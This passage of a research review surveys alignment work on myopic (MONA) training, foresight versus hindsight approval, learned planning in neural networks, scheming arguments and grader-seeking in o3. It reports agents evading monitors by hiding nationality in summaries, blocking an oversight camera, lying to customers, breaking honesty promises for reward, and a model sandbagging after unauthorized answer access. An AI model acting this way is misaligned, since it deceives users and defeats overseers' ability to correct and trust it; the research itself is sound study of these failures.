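Ordinary training gives easy tests an extra 0.307 points of reward. MONA removes nearly all of that advantage, but still slightly favours easy tests because they are harder to get wrong. The approval did not specifically reward thorough tests. The MONA agents probably wrote them because Gemini already tended to, and short-sighted training did little to discourage it.

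Starting habits also mattered in early versions of this task, where the model hardly ever cheated and both kinds of training produced safe behaviour. A further experiment, with two agents bidding against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA, so there was no cheating for MONA to prevent.

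### Loans and a hidden nationality

The second experiment tested whether an agent would pass itself information that it wasn't supposed to use. Gemini read an invented loan application, wrote a summary, and then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the summary. A monitor penalized any summary that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality.

The researchers designed the data so that using nationality would earn a higher score. An applicant's cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) predicted the right decision 70% of the time. Nationality predicted it every time, because the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

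Over five runs of each kind, the MONA agents scored roughly 0.4 and the ordinary agents scored well above that. The monitor penalized almost nothing in either group, so the ordinary agents' summaries were conveying nationality without the monitor detecting it. To confirm this, the researchers swapped the nationality in each application and changed nothing else, not even the answer they counted as right. The score of an agent that relied only on nationality would fall from 1 to −1. The ordinary agents' scores dropped sharply, while the MONA agents' scores didn't change.

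An agent can learn to conceal its reasons even if nobody punishes it for showing them. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the ordinary agent earned points for mentioning nationality, but it still passed the information on without doing so. They think Gemini already avoided the subject before this training began.

It was less clear that this cheating needed two steps, because the ordinary agents began with something close to a single-step trick and only later learned a multi-step one. Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and tested how well it decided. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent itself, so the summaries alone could sway an ordinary reader. Later the agent did much better than the copy, because it had learned to write summaries that it could read better than anyone else.

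### Blocking the camera

The last experiment used a much simpler world, a four-by-four grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent gains 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors it and ends the run when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can then push both boxes into the hole.

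As an invented example, suppose pushing one box in takes 8 moves, and blocking the camera and pushing both in takes 25. The intended behaviour earns 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 and the cheat earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. An agent that adds up its rewards over the whole run will prefer to cheat.

This world is small enough to calculate the best behaviour exactly, so the researchers could vary the horizon, meaning how many moves of reward the agent counted. MONA counts one move, and ordinary training counts the whole run. At horizons in between, the agent adds its rewards over the next few moves to the overseer's approval of the state it reaches. When that approval was good, the agent behaved as intended at short horizons and cheated more often as the horizon grew.

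When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon at which it did well without cheating. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon, but it cheated less than it did with very noisy approval.

In a version with more boxes, the more boxes it took to block the camera, the longer the horizon could be before cheating appeared. This doesn't help designers choose a horizon, because they don't know the length of the shortest cheat in advance.

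These results also answer the concern that the agents' good behaviour in the coding experiment may have come from Gemini's habits. The researchers started one agent with a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA trained it out of cheating in about as many steps as it needed to teach a new agent the task.

But the researchers calculated approval in the grid experiment from the reward they really wanted, which subtracts a point for a second box. An overseer who could give this approval would already know what was wrong with the cheat. The two experiments with language models are better evidence that MONA works when the overseer doesn't know this, because the approval in those experiments didn't take into account easy tests or how a summary might affect a later decision.

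### When approval comes from playing the action forward

The result closest to the original objection came from changing the source of approval in the loan task. In the main experiment, a language model read each summary and rated it. In the new version, the researchers gave each summary to a copy of the model that training did not change, and had it make the loan decision. They used the score of that decision as the approval for the summary.

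This looks like a better forecast because it measures how useful the summary is. It also keeps the agent from working with its later self, since a different model makes the decision. But the cheating returned, even though training was as short-sighted as before. The agent quickly learned to write summaries that did not state the applicant's nationality but still led the frozen model to use it. Swapping nationalities confirmed that the loan decisions depended on nationality.

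No credit had passed from the second step to the first. The approval itself contained the result of the second step, so rewarding the summary for its approval also rewarded it for the decision that followed. This is the fourth way of constructing approval in a list that Farquhar and colleagues give, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | How a cheat could still earn it |
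|---|---|
| 1. Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | They misjudge the action |
| 2. Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent persuades them that a bad action is useful |
| 3. Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster sees that the cheat will score well and doesn't mention why |
| 4. Finishes the task themselves in an accurate simulation | The agent nudges them into completing the cheat |
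| 5. Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Any cheat that works in the simulation |
| 6. Watches the real result and shares out credit as ordinary training does | Any cheat that ordinary training would reward |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second way to be right in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. The danger can quickly return with the third, a prediction market, in which traders bet on an outcome and the price serves as a forecast. A trader who noticed that a summary carried the applicant's nationality would bet on a high score and have no reason to tell Hugh. Hugh would then approve of the cheat because of a correct forecast.

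The paper nevertheless lists prediction markets among the ways to produce approval. In a later explanation, the researchers were stricter and wrote that approval means asking a human whether an action is likely to have good consequences, without letting the human use a highly accurate simulator, such as a prediction market, to look at the future and then rate it. They want Hugh's foresight to be good enough to guide the agent, but to include only paths to success that a trusted person can follow.

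### How much foresight is too much

Ngo had argued that an overseer who could see far enough ahead to train a competitive agent would probably see far enough to reward manipulation too. The loan result fits this argument well. Playing the summary forward predicted the score very accurately, and the agent trained on those predictions cheated.

Two of the paper's theorems support the same conclusion. In the first, the overseer's approval equals the total future reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from the next state. Short-sighted training with that approval finds a policy that is also optimal for ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues present this as good news, since it shows that MONA need not reduce performance. The result repeats Ngo's algebra, because immediate reward plus the best future reward is Q*(s,a). But if the reward has a flaw, the optimal policy exploits it.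 In the grid example, an overseer who perfectly predicted the points would value the first move towards the camera at 1.75. A first move towards the hole would get about 1.73, because the agent could still turn back and cheat by making two extra moves.

So approval protects against a cheat only where it differs from a perfect forecast of the score. Hugh's approval can differ from that forecast either because he doesn't foresee the cheat or because he foresees it and disapproves.

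The second theorem concerns an expert who rates each action by how well things would go if the expert took over immediately afterwards. An agent trained on those ratings will do at least as well as the expert from every starting point, and may do better. Suppose Hugh, the expert, would play a certain chess move and then win half of his games. If he would win 60% after a different move, Arthur, the agent, plays that move and makes the same comparison again next turn. Arthur can therefore exceed the limit that Hugh's own play seemed to set, whereas an agent that merely imitated Hugh would keep playing the weaker move.

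But the theorem needs the exact value of letting the expert take over, and the obvious way to get it is to simulate the expert finishing the task many times. Approval of that kind let cheating back into the loan task. If Hugh only guesses how well he would do, the approval is safer, but the guarantee depends on his guess being right. Both theorems guarantee good performance for approval that tracks results very closely.

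Still, the loan experiment tested only part of Ngo's dilemma. The frozen model made a decision, a fixed rule turned it into points, and nobody asked why the summary had worked. Ngo's overseer looks ahead, sees what the agent is planning and is swayed by it. A person who looked ahead and realized that the decision would depend on nationality could have rated the summary at zero. The experiment shows that an accurate forecast of a flawed score brings the cheating back, but it doesn't show that this would happen if the forecast went to someone who could object to it.

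The main experiments also did not test the other half of the dilemma, that an overseer with weaker foresight cannot train a competitive agent. The MONA agents performed well, writing better programs than the ordinary agents and making loan decisions about as good as cash flow data allows. But these tasks required almost no foresight from the overseer, who only had to check whether a test was correct or whether a summary mentioned nationality. None required the overseer to judge a step like the bolt in Ngo's example, which makes sense only as part of a rocket built months later.

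The experiments therefore support the idea that there is a range in which approval is both safe and useful on easy tasks, but the width of that range on hard tasks is unknown. Researchers could measure it with a task in which the best honest plan and the best cheat both begin with an odd-looking step. They could start with a poor forecaster and gradually make it more accurate. If agents learned the honest plan at a level of accuracy that did not yet reward the cheat, such a range would exist. If the honest plan and the cheat always appeared together, Ngo would be right.

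### Where hindsight does better

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the same month as the first version of *MONA*, recommends nearly the opposite. It argues that relying on foresight makes human ratings misleading, and that raters should see the outcome before they give a score.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise customers on purchases. Only the chatbot could see a table of three products' features. Another language model played the customer, chose a product or none, and rated the service. The researchers also scored how well each customer had really done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something unsuitable scored −1. The score for a suitable purchase was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

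Suppose a customer insists on an 8K television and none of the three televisions available is 8K. If the chatbot says so, the customer leaves and the customer's result is 0. If it claims that one of them is 8K, the customer buys it and the result is −1. Customers who rated the service immediately tended to prefer the chatbot that claimed to have what they wanted. As training on these ratings continued, satisfaction rose steadily while the customers' real results fell below zero.

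In the other version, customers rated the service after a simulation showed them what they had bought. Satisfaction and real results rose together, and the chatbot admitted when no product was suitable. A study with human participants also favoured the chatbots trained with hindsight. Liang and colleagues explain that a chatbot can influence what a customer expects, but can't influence a simulation that doesn't use what the chatbot said. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, because the chatbot gains nothing by exploiting errors it cannot affect.

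Farquhar and colleagues reply that misleading a customer in one conversation is a single-step hack, which MONA was not meant to prevent. They would rather keep foresight approval, because hindsight rewards multi-step hacks, and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving the overseer better help.

In the shop experiment, the customer's forecast was wrong, but the simulated result showed what the customer cared about, so seeing it corrected the rating. In the loan experiment, the result itself was measured wrongly because the data rewarded decisions based on nationality, so looking at the result more closely only passed on the error. Hindsight therefore helps when people can measure an outcome well but predict it badly, though it helps little when an agent can make a bad outcome look good, as in Ngo's example of ten actions that together trick Hugh.

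A limited amount of hindsight might avoid the worst of both problems. Discussing an agent that uses a computer, Shah said he would probably let the overseer see the immediate result of each click. This would prevent many silly errors, and the agent could still gain nothing from later events. He also expected an overseer's occasional mistakes to do little harm in such cases. If Hugh approves of opening a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, he can approve of returning to the previous page at the next step.

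### A learned overseer

The approval in the grid world came from an exact calculation, which nobody will have for a real task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that calculation with approval learned from examples. One simple model estimated the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the chance that it would lead to blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

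| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

The first two rows come from data that DeepMind released, which Heath checked and repackaged without repeating the full training. Only the last row is a new result, and it is weak evidence about safety because the agent failed at the task nearly nine times out of ten. An agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has few chances to block the camera first.

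The training was also very short. Heath's best run lasted 1,536 moves, enough for about thirty full-length episodes in the grid, while DeepMind's agents trained for about a million. Heath ran most settings only once. Heath says that with more training, the agent might have learned the task, learned to cheat, or done neither.

The learned overseer also needed labeled examples of cheating, so someone must already have recognized the cheat. MONA is supposed to work without that knowledge. A more demanding test would train the overseer before anyone had found the cheat. Heath also proposes testing approval based on simulated outcomes in the grid, which would show whether the loan experiment's result holds there.

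### What the method gives up

MONA does not prevent cheating that fits within one step. In the coding task, an agent could write a program that recognized each test and printed the expected answer. The penalty for long programs discouraged this, but short-sighted training did not. A single step in that task could run to 4,096 tokens, or several pages of text, which leaves plenty of room for an agent to search for Hugh's mistakes as Turner described. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep each step small enough to judge accurately and too small to do unacceptable harm. They concede that this might severely restrict a very capable agent.

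Shorter steps and horizons also make agents less capable. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer rating that move in advance would have rated it poorly, so MONA would have trouble producing it. In the comments on *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant rules MONA out mainly because it would not be capable enough. If that is right, developers who compete on capability will avoid it, however safe it is.

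Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought cheating was still easy to notice and correct and the risks were limited. They made an exception for cases where developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures. Training an agent against an imperfect monitor, they wrote, is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor misses. Their general advice was soon out of date, since the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a cheat with many steps and a real victim.

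MONA also doesn't rule out multi-step cheating. The first half of a cheat may happen to look good by itself, so Hugh approves of it for innocent reasons, and the agent is then one step away from the second half. Farquhar and colleagues think agents will rarely stumble on dangerous plans this way, because outcomes that look good but are secretly bad are hard to reach by accident. Their argument is stronger for long plans than for cheats of two or three steps.

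They also don't guarantee what goals a trained model will have. MONA removes a reward for preparing later cheats, but a model may already have goals from earlier training and pursue them without that reward. It could even use one approved action to commit its later selves to such a goal. The participant who doubted MONA's ability also worried that a set-up meant to produce only short-term desires might accidentally produce long-term ones. All of these experiments measured what agents did, so an agent with a long-term goal would also have passed if it had no reason to act on that goal in a grid or a loan office.

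## 2019 to 2026: Whether trained models contain goal-directed search, and what it aims at

Researchers need to know how a trained model works inside to find out whether it has a goal that it isn't yet acting on. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) hypothesized that training may produce a model that runs its own search, with an objective nobody chose. Researchers have since found planning inside networks with no built-in planner. They know much less about what such planning aims at, though a 2026 experiment suggests that some models increasingly do whatever they expect a grader to reward, even when their developers want something else.

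Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Behaviour alone can't establish that a system does this. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did the searching. Training is also a search, through possible settings of a network's weights, and it often produces a network that, like the bottle cap, does no searching of its own. But it may instead produce a learned optimizer, a network that runs its own search, and the objective of that search can differ from the one used in training.

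"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze. Every door in training is red, so an agent that searches for doors earns the same reward as one that searches for red things. If the doors are then blue and the maze contains red objects, the second agent will navigate just as skilfully to a red object instead of the door.

### When training would favour a search

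Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers mainly in systems that face many different situations. They measured effort in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy, and training can supply P bits in total. It can spend f(x) of these on building a search that then contributes x bits in whatever situation the model meets. The rest has to be divided among the N kinds, so the effort available in each situation is:

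(P − f(x))/N + x

As an invented example, let P be 1,000, and suppose that a search worth 20 bits costs 400 bits to build.

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation without a search | Bits per situation with a search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 + 20 = 80 |
| 20 | 50 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 + 20 = 26 |

Tuning a separate response for each kind of situation works better in training than building the search when there are fewer than 20 kinds, and worse when there are more. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it explains why a tic-tac-toe program can rely on fixed rules while a program that acts in the wider world might not be able to.

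They also expected training to be more likely to produce a model that searches if it is biased towards simple models. A general method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than every turn in one very long maze, so training might find the general method even if it only ever used that maze. Large networks and networks with a memory have more room to run a search. Training a model to predict people should also make search more likely, because people plan, and a model that can reason about someone else's planning could use the same process to make its own plans.

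Other conditions make a search less likely. A model that has to answer quickly does better with rules worked out in advance. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never produce a search if a partly formed one doesn't improve the network's performance.

Predicting approval always meets the condition about people, because Arthur has to predict Hugh. A general assistant also faces very diverse situations, and a large language model that keeps notes has both size and memory. An errand robot meets fewer of the conditions. Rating one action at a time limits how far back training passes credit, but it doesn't change any of this, because the situations are just as varied and Hugh is just as hard to predict.

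In 2019 the question was entirely theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues didn't think that existing systems contained dangerous learned optimizers, and noted that it would be hard to tell without a precise definition of "optimizer". They assumed that a model with an internal search would have a coherent objective, but weren't sure that search was necessary or sufficient for one.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

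Some of the clearest evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without that search. The network alone proposes a move in a single pass and still plays very well.

They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not, because these seemed likely to require thinking ahead. In each puzzle, the network has to find a first move whose value depends on the opponent's reply and the network's own next move, which is the third move in the sequence when each player's moves are counted separately.

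To see what information the network uses, they changed a detail of the position that affected which move was best, and ran the network on the altered board. They then copied the internal activity for one square from this run into a run on the original board, a technique called activation patching. If the network's choice changes, the activity on that square must have carried information that affects the choice. Patching the square where the third move would land had an average effect large enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands. On average, that effect would reduce the probability only from 50% to about 37%.

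Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, would reduce a 50% chance of the right move to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a small model that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal activity. It was 92% accurate at identifying where the third move would land. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe can't have been working out the move by itself.

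These tests followed one line of play, so they show that the network looks ahead, but not that it compares alternative lines as a search does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several possible sequences of moves. How far ahead it looks varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that look-ahead doesn't always determine the move, because preferences the network learned in training can override it.

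This result is especially relevant to approval-direction because of how Leela's developers trained the network. They trained it to copy the conclusions of searches that an earlier model had run, and scored its answer to each position separately, though the same network also estimates who will win. Arthur's training would be similar if he learned to predict the rating Hugh would give after hours of thought, with Hugh in place of the tree search. Soares and Taylor had argued that predicting a person who thinks at length may take planning, and predicting the tree search did. But chess is a favourable test of their argument, because it rewards looking ahead more than most tasks do, and Jenner and colleagues chose hard positions.

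*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that gradient descent can gradually build a search in networks of the type used in language models, when they train on carefully chosen examples of step-by-step reasoning. In a network with k layers, the search can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, which is 9 steps for 6 layers and 129 for 10. Ordinary training data is much less orderly, so the proof does not show that ordinary training is likely to produce a search.

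### Plans in a box-pushing agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. One wrong push can leave a box stuck and make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game through reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no model of the game to plan with, but it had a memory and could run three rounds of internal computation before each move.

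Bush and colleagues said that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result. They trained probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, the probes' outputs usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

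The agent also revised its routes as it computed. In one example, it first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. It seemed to build routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, working on several at once. When the researchers had it wait five moves before starting, the extra computation made its plans more accurate.

They then edited the agent's plans in puzzles they had designed with a short route and a long one. They changed the agent's internal activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. The table gives the share of puzzles that the agent then solved by the long route. The ranges cover edits to each of the network's three layers, and the control used random changes of similar size.

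| Route edited | Edited plan | Random change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| The path of a box | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

This agent fits the definition of a learned optimizer better than the chess network does, because it appears to build candidate plans and discard the ones that fail. Its plans can also extend to the end of the puzzle. But it learned from results rather than approval, and in every test it tried to solve the puzzle, as its designers wanted, so it supports the cognition claim but not the motive claim. Bush and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether a general type of agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

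### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers have also found planning in language models, though they seem less likely to develop it. In the first stage of training, a model predicts each token of an existing text, and training scores each prediction separately. Because the text is fixed, the model can't choose the current token to make the next one easier to predict.

In 2025 Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model writes a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. They had expected it to improvise and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

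When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, and the words in the middle of the line also changed. In 25 other poems, they inserted a planned word such as "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found planning features in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

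One of the researchers in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains why scoring each token separately can still reward planning. If someone asks what to call a person who studies the stars, the answer is "An astronomer". To predict "An" rather than "A", the model has to know which noun is coming, so planning the later word improves its score on the current one.

A second route is the pre-caching that Wu and colleagues found, in which a model prepares information it won't need until later. Scoring each word separately therefore doesn't make a model's internal computation short-sighted. MONA doesn't change this within a step, so a chatbot can still plan its whole reply.

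Anthropic had also given Claude further training after the first stage, so its planning might have come from that training. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 open models, most of them in versions with and without such training. They took the average difference in internal activity between lines that end in one rhyme and lines that end in another, then added it to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. Most models switched to the second rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

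To check whether a model had prepared for its rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply that word again. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have been leading towards it. They found some planning even in models with 1 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text, so that training is enough to produce a little planning. Planning was stronger in larger models and in those with further training.

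Hanna and Ameisen (2026) were more cautious in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, counting a model as planning only if it internally represents a later word and that representation both causes the model to produce the word and shapes the words leading up to it. They tested five models from the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Disabling that model's features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening similar features in smaller models often corrected their mistakes.

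Couplets were harder. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, and Hanna and Ameisen could switch it to a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the lines it wrote after the switch led to the new rhyme no better than its original lines did. The model represented the sound it needed but did little to shape the line toward it. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that planning several tokens ahead was rare even in this model.

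A model can also contain information about a later word without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to read the coming rhyme from a model's internal activity at the line break. In all three model families tested, the probes worked better in larger models. But replacing that activity with activity from a couplet with another rhyme changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of attempts. (The 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because they used only five pairs of prompts.) The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or in Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice the size of the Gemma model. Those models still referred back to the last word of the first line.

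This weakens some of the evidence from Maar and colleagues. In most of their models, the intervention worked only at the last word of the first line, and may just have changed which word the model was rhyming with. Their other results are less affected, since a model that changes "an" to "a" is adjusting to a noun it hasn't written yet.

Two later papers make a similar point about probes. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that information a probe finds about later events in a story may reflect anticipation, or may just help with the current prediction. *Before the Choice* (2026) discusses signs that a model represents correct paths it doesn't take. The model may have worked out where those paths lead, or it may only have stored how places connect, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the paths itself.

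| System | What training scored | How far ahead it planned |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's chess network | Agreement with an earlier model's search, one position at a time | Third move in Jenner and colleagues' tests, up to seven in Cruz's |
| Sokoban agent | Results in the game | To the end of the puzzle |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Each token of existing text, followed by further training | To the end of the next line |
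| Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters | Each token of existing text, followed by further training | Usually no more than a few tokens |

Nobody trained any of these systems on foresight approval, though the chess network comes close. They are still good evidence for a modest version of the cognition claim, that training can produce planning nobody designed, even when it scores each answer separately. They don't show that predicting approval *requires* planning. Ma and Rui's results suggest that a model can often rhyme by looking up the rhyming word only when it needs it.

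The language models in these tests are also small by current standards. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on a model to plan, because it has to continue from its own words. If it writes "a" when it needed "an", it has to continue from that mistake, whereas in the first stage of training it continues from the correct word regardless of what it predicted. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so some of their planning is visible without a probe.

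### From planning to wanting

Researchers who find search inside a model still have to work out what it aims at. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two pictures of a goal-directed model. In a "clean" model, the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, so training could replace the goal without changing the machinery. In a "messy" model, a tangle of habits, tastes and impulses produces behaviour that looks goal-directed. People seem to be somewhere in between. They can plan for a task they have never done before, but they also act on impulse, such as when they take a biscuit because they walked past the tin.

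The distinction matters for scheming, in which a model behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A model that learns from human ratings to answer short requests may earn much of its reward through good habits, with some planning when a request needs it. To be a schemer, its good behaviour would have to depend on a calculation about long-term power, and it would have to be ready to drop those habits if the calculation changed. Carlsmith therefore thinks scheming may require more goal-direction than the training tasks do.

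A schemer might also do the work less well. Carlsmith imagines two applicants for a job on a factory farm, an animal rights advocate who wants to donate the wages and someone who simply enjoys the work. The advocate would probably perform worse, because compassion would interfere. If a model's values and abilities are similarly entangled, training might favour a model that likes its tasks over one that only tolerates them. But Carlsmith doesn't regard messy models as safe, since people are messy too and some of them seek power.

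Steven Byrnes is more pessimistic. In *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that an AI will learn to want power if its rewards depend only on how it behaves. However closely people watch the AI, it will sometimes be rewarded for breaking a rule without getting caught. Such cases may be trivial, but Byrnes expects the AI to generalize from them and end up wanting to escape human control if it were confident of getting away with it.

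Byrnes compares this to a child who climbs a playground frame, enjoys being high up, and then wants to climb the highest mountain in the world or go into space. The child can't do either and is easy to stop, but a parent could prevent the wish only by keeping the child off every hill and tree. Byrnes's claim is likewise about what the AI would want, not whether it would ever get a safe chance to escape.

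One critic, who supports MONA, replied that rewards cover only a limited period, so training never rewards a secret bid for power that would bring benefits only later. Suppose an agent's tasks last a day and its developers reward it each evening. Training can reinforce a misleading report that improves that day's score, but not the agent copying itself to an outside computer, which might be useful in a month. The critic thought that the period was still too short for bids for power to bring benefits, even in ordinary training on results, and that short-sighted training would keep it short. The critic agreed that wishes for power might form anyway, but objected to Byrnes treating this as nearly certain.

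Byrnes answered that an agent's goals can extend beyond the period its rewards cover. For example, his ten-year-old has a 30-year career plan. He was thinking mainly of future AI that learns more like a brain does, and he made weaker claims about language models. Another participant expected T to grow, perhaps to a year or even ten years, because much of the most valuable work depends on long memory and is hard to divide into short tasks.

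The critic's reply is strongest for approval-direction, where T is a single step. Training then gives Arthur no direct reason to prepare for later steps, so a long-term motive would have to arise through generalization. That could still happen, because Hugh will sometimes rate an action highly when it has fooled him. Christiano simply assumed that his robot with the false memory would generalize this way.

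Byrnes's argument also depends on the overseer seeing only behaviour, so it would not apply in the same way if Hugh also rated Arthur's thinking, as Christiano proposed in 2014. Byrnes had also argued that AI helpers wouldn't catch everything. The critic replied that they only have to be good enough that the agent can't exploit their mistakes systematically, which is difficult but well short of perfect.

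### Whether models pursue the score

Models trained on scores could learn to pursue high scores as a goal in itself. This is hard to detect because, whenever the score rewards the intended behaviour, a model with this goal behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to tell the two apart. They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

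The experiment used two copies of the same model, each trained on a different set of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then received a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If the model gives the grader's preferences more weight than the leadership's, the first copy should break the promise more often.

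They could have described the grader in the prompt, but a capable model might not believe the description, or might recognize that it was being tested. In one such case, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its abilities, without safety training. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

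| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the later point, whether the model kept its word depended mostly on what it predicted the grader would reward. Its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. In another example, a user asked for an odd number, but the model gave an even one because a grader would reward that.

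Better absorption of the documents can't explain most of the trend, because it would have made the late version more sensitive to everyone's preferences. Højmark and colleagues checked this with harmless points of coding style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. They set the grader's preferences against those of users or developers, and also set users' preferences against developers'. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader, while its choices between users and developers changed comparatively little.

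The habit can also spread to new settings. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On tasks it had not been trained on, changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 points for the original model. They also cite earlier experiments in which training a model to cheat openly made it misbehave in unrelated situations.

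Some models also adjust their answers for whoever might check them. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's tests in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

These results bear on Turner's objection, which applies to a trained system only if it has come to aim at ratings. The late version of o3 had partly come to do so, though nobody designed it to. In one sense, it was behaving as an approval-directed agent should, but the grader rewarded behavior that the people in charge didn't want. If Hugh gave the ratings, the same disposition would make Arthur do what Hugh wanted wherever Hugh judged correctly, and exploit Hugh's mistakes elsewhere.

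The strength of this evidence for the motive claim depends on why the model follows the grader. A model might value a high score for its own sake, or want it only to keep its developers from changing some other goal. Højmark and colleagues can't distinguish these motives with their test, because both kinds of model do what the grader rewards. If the grader lost its power, a model with another goal would have no further reason to please it, while one that valued the score might try to take control of the scoring. The experiment shows that training can produce an aim that conflicts with the developers' wishes, which is part of the motive claim, but not that the aim extends beyond the current task.

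It also provides little evidence about versions of o3 that had safety training, or about other kinds of task. A model might reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation. Further training may not remove this behavior, because a model that predicts its grader correctly gets full reward, so training has nothing to correct.

Both models learned from results, so the experiment doesn't show what foresight approval would do. Short-sighted training would probably not prevent this kind of score-seeking, since predicting the grader raises the score immediately. It might still stop a model from learning to give up a high score now to get more later.

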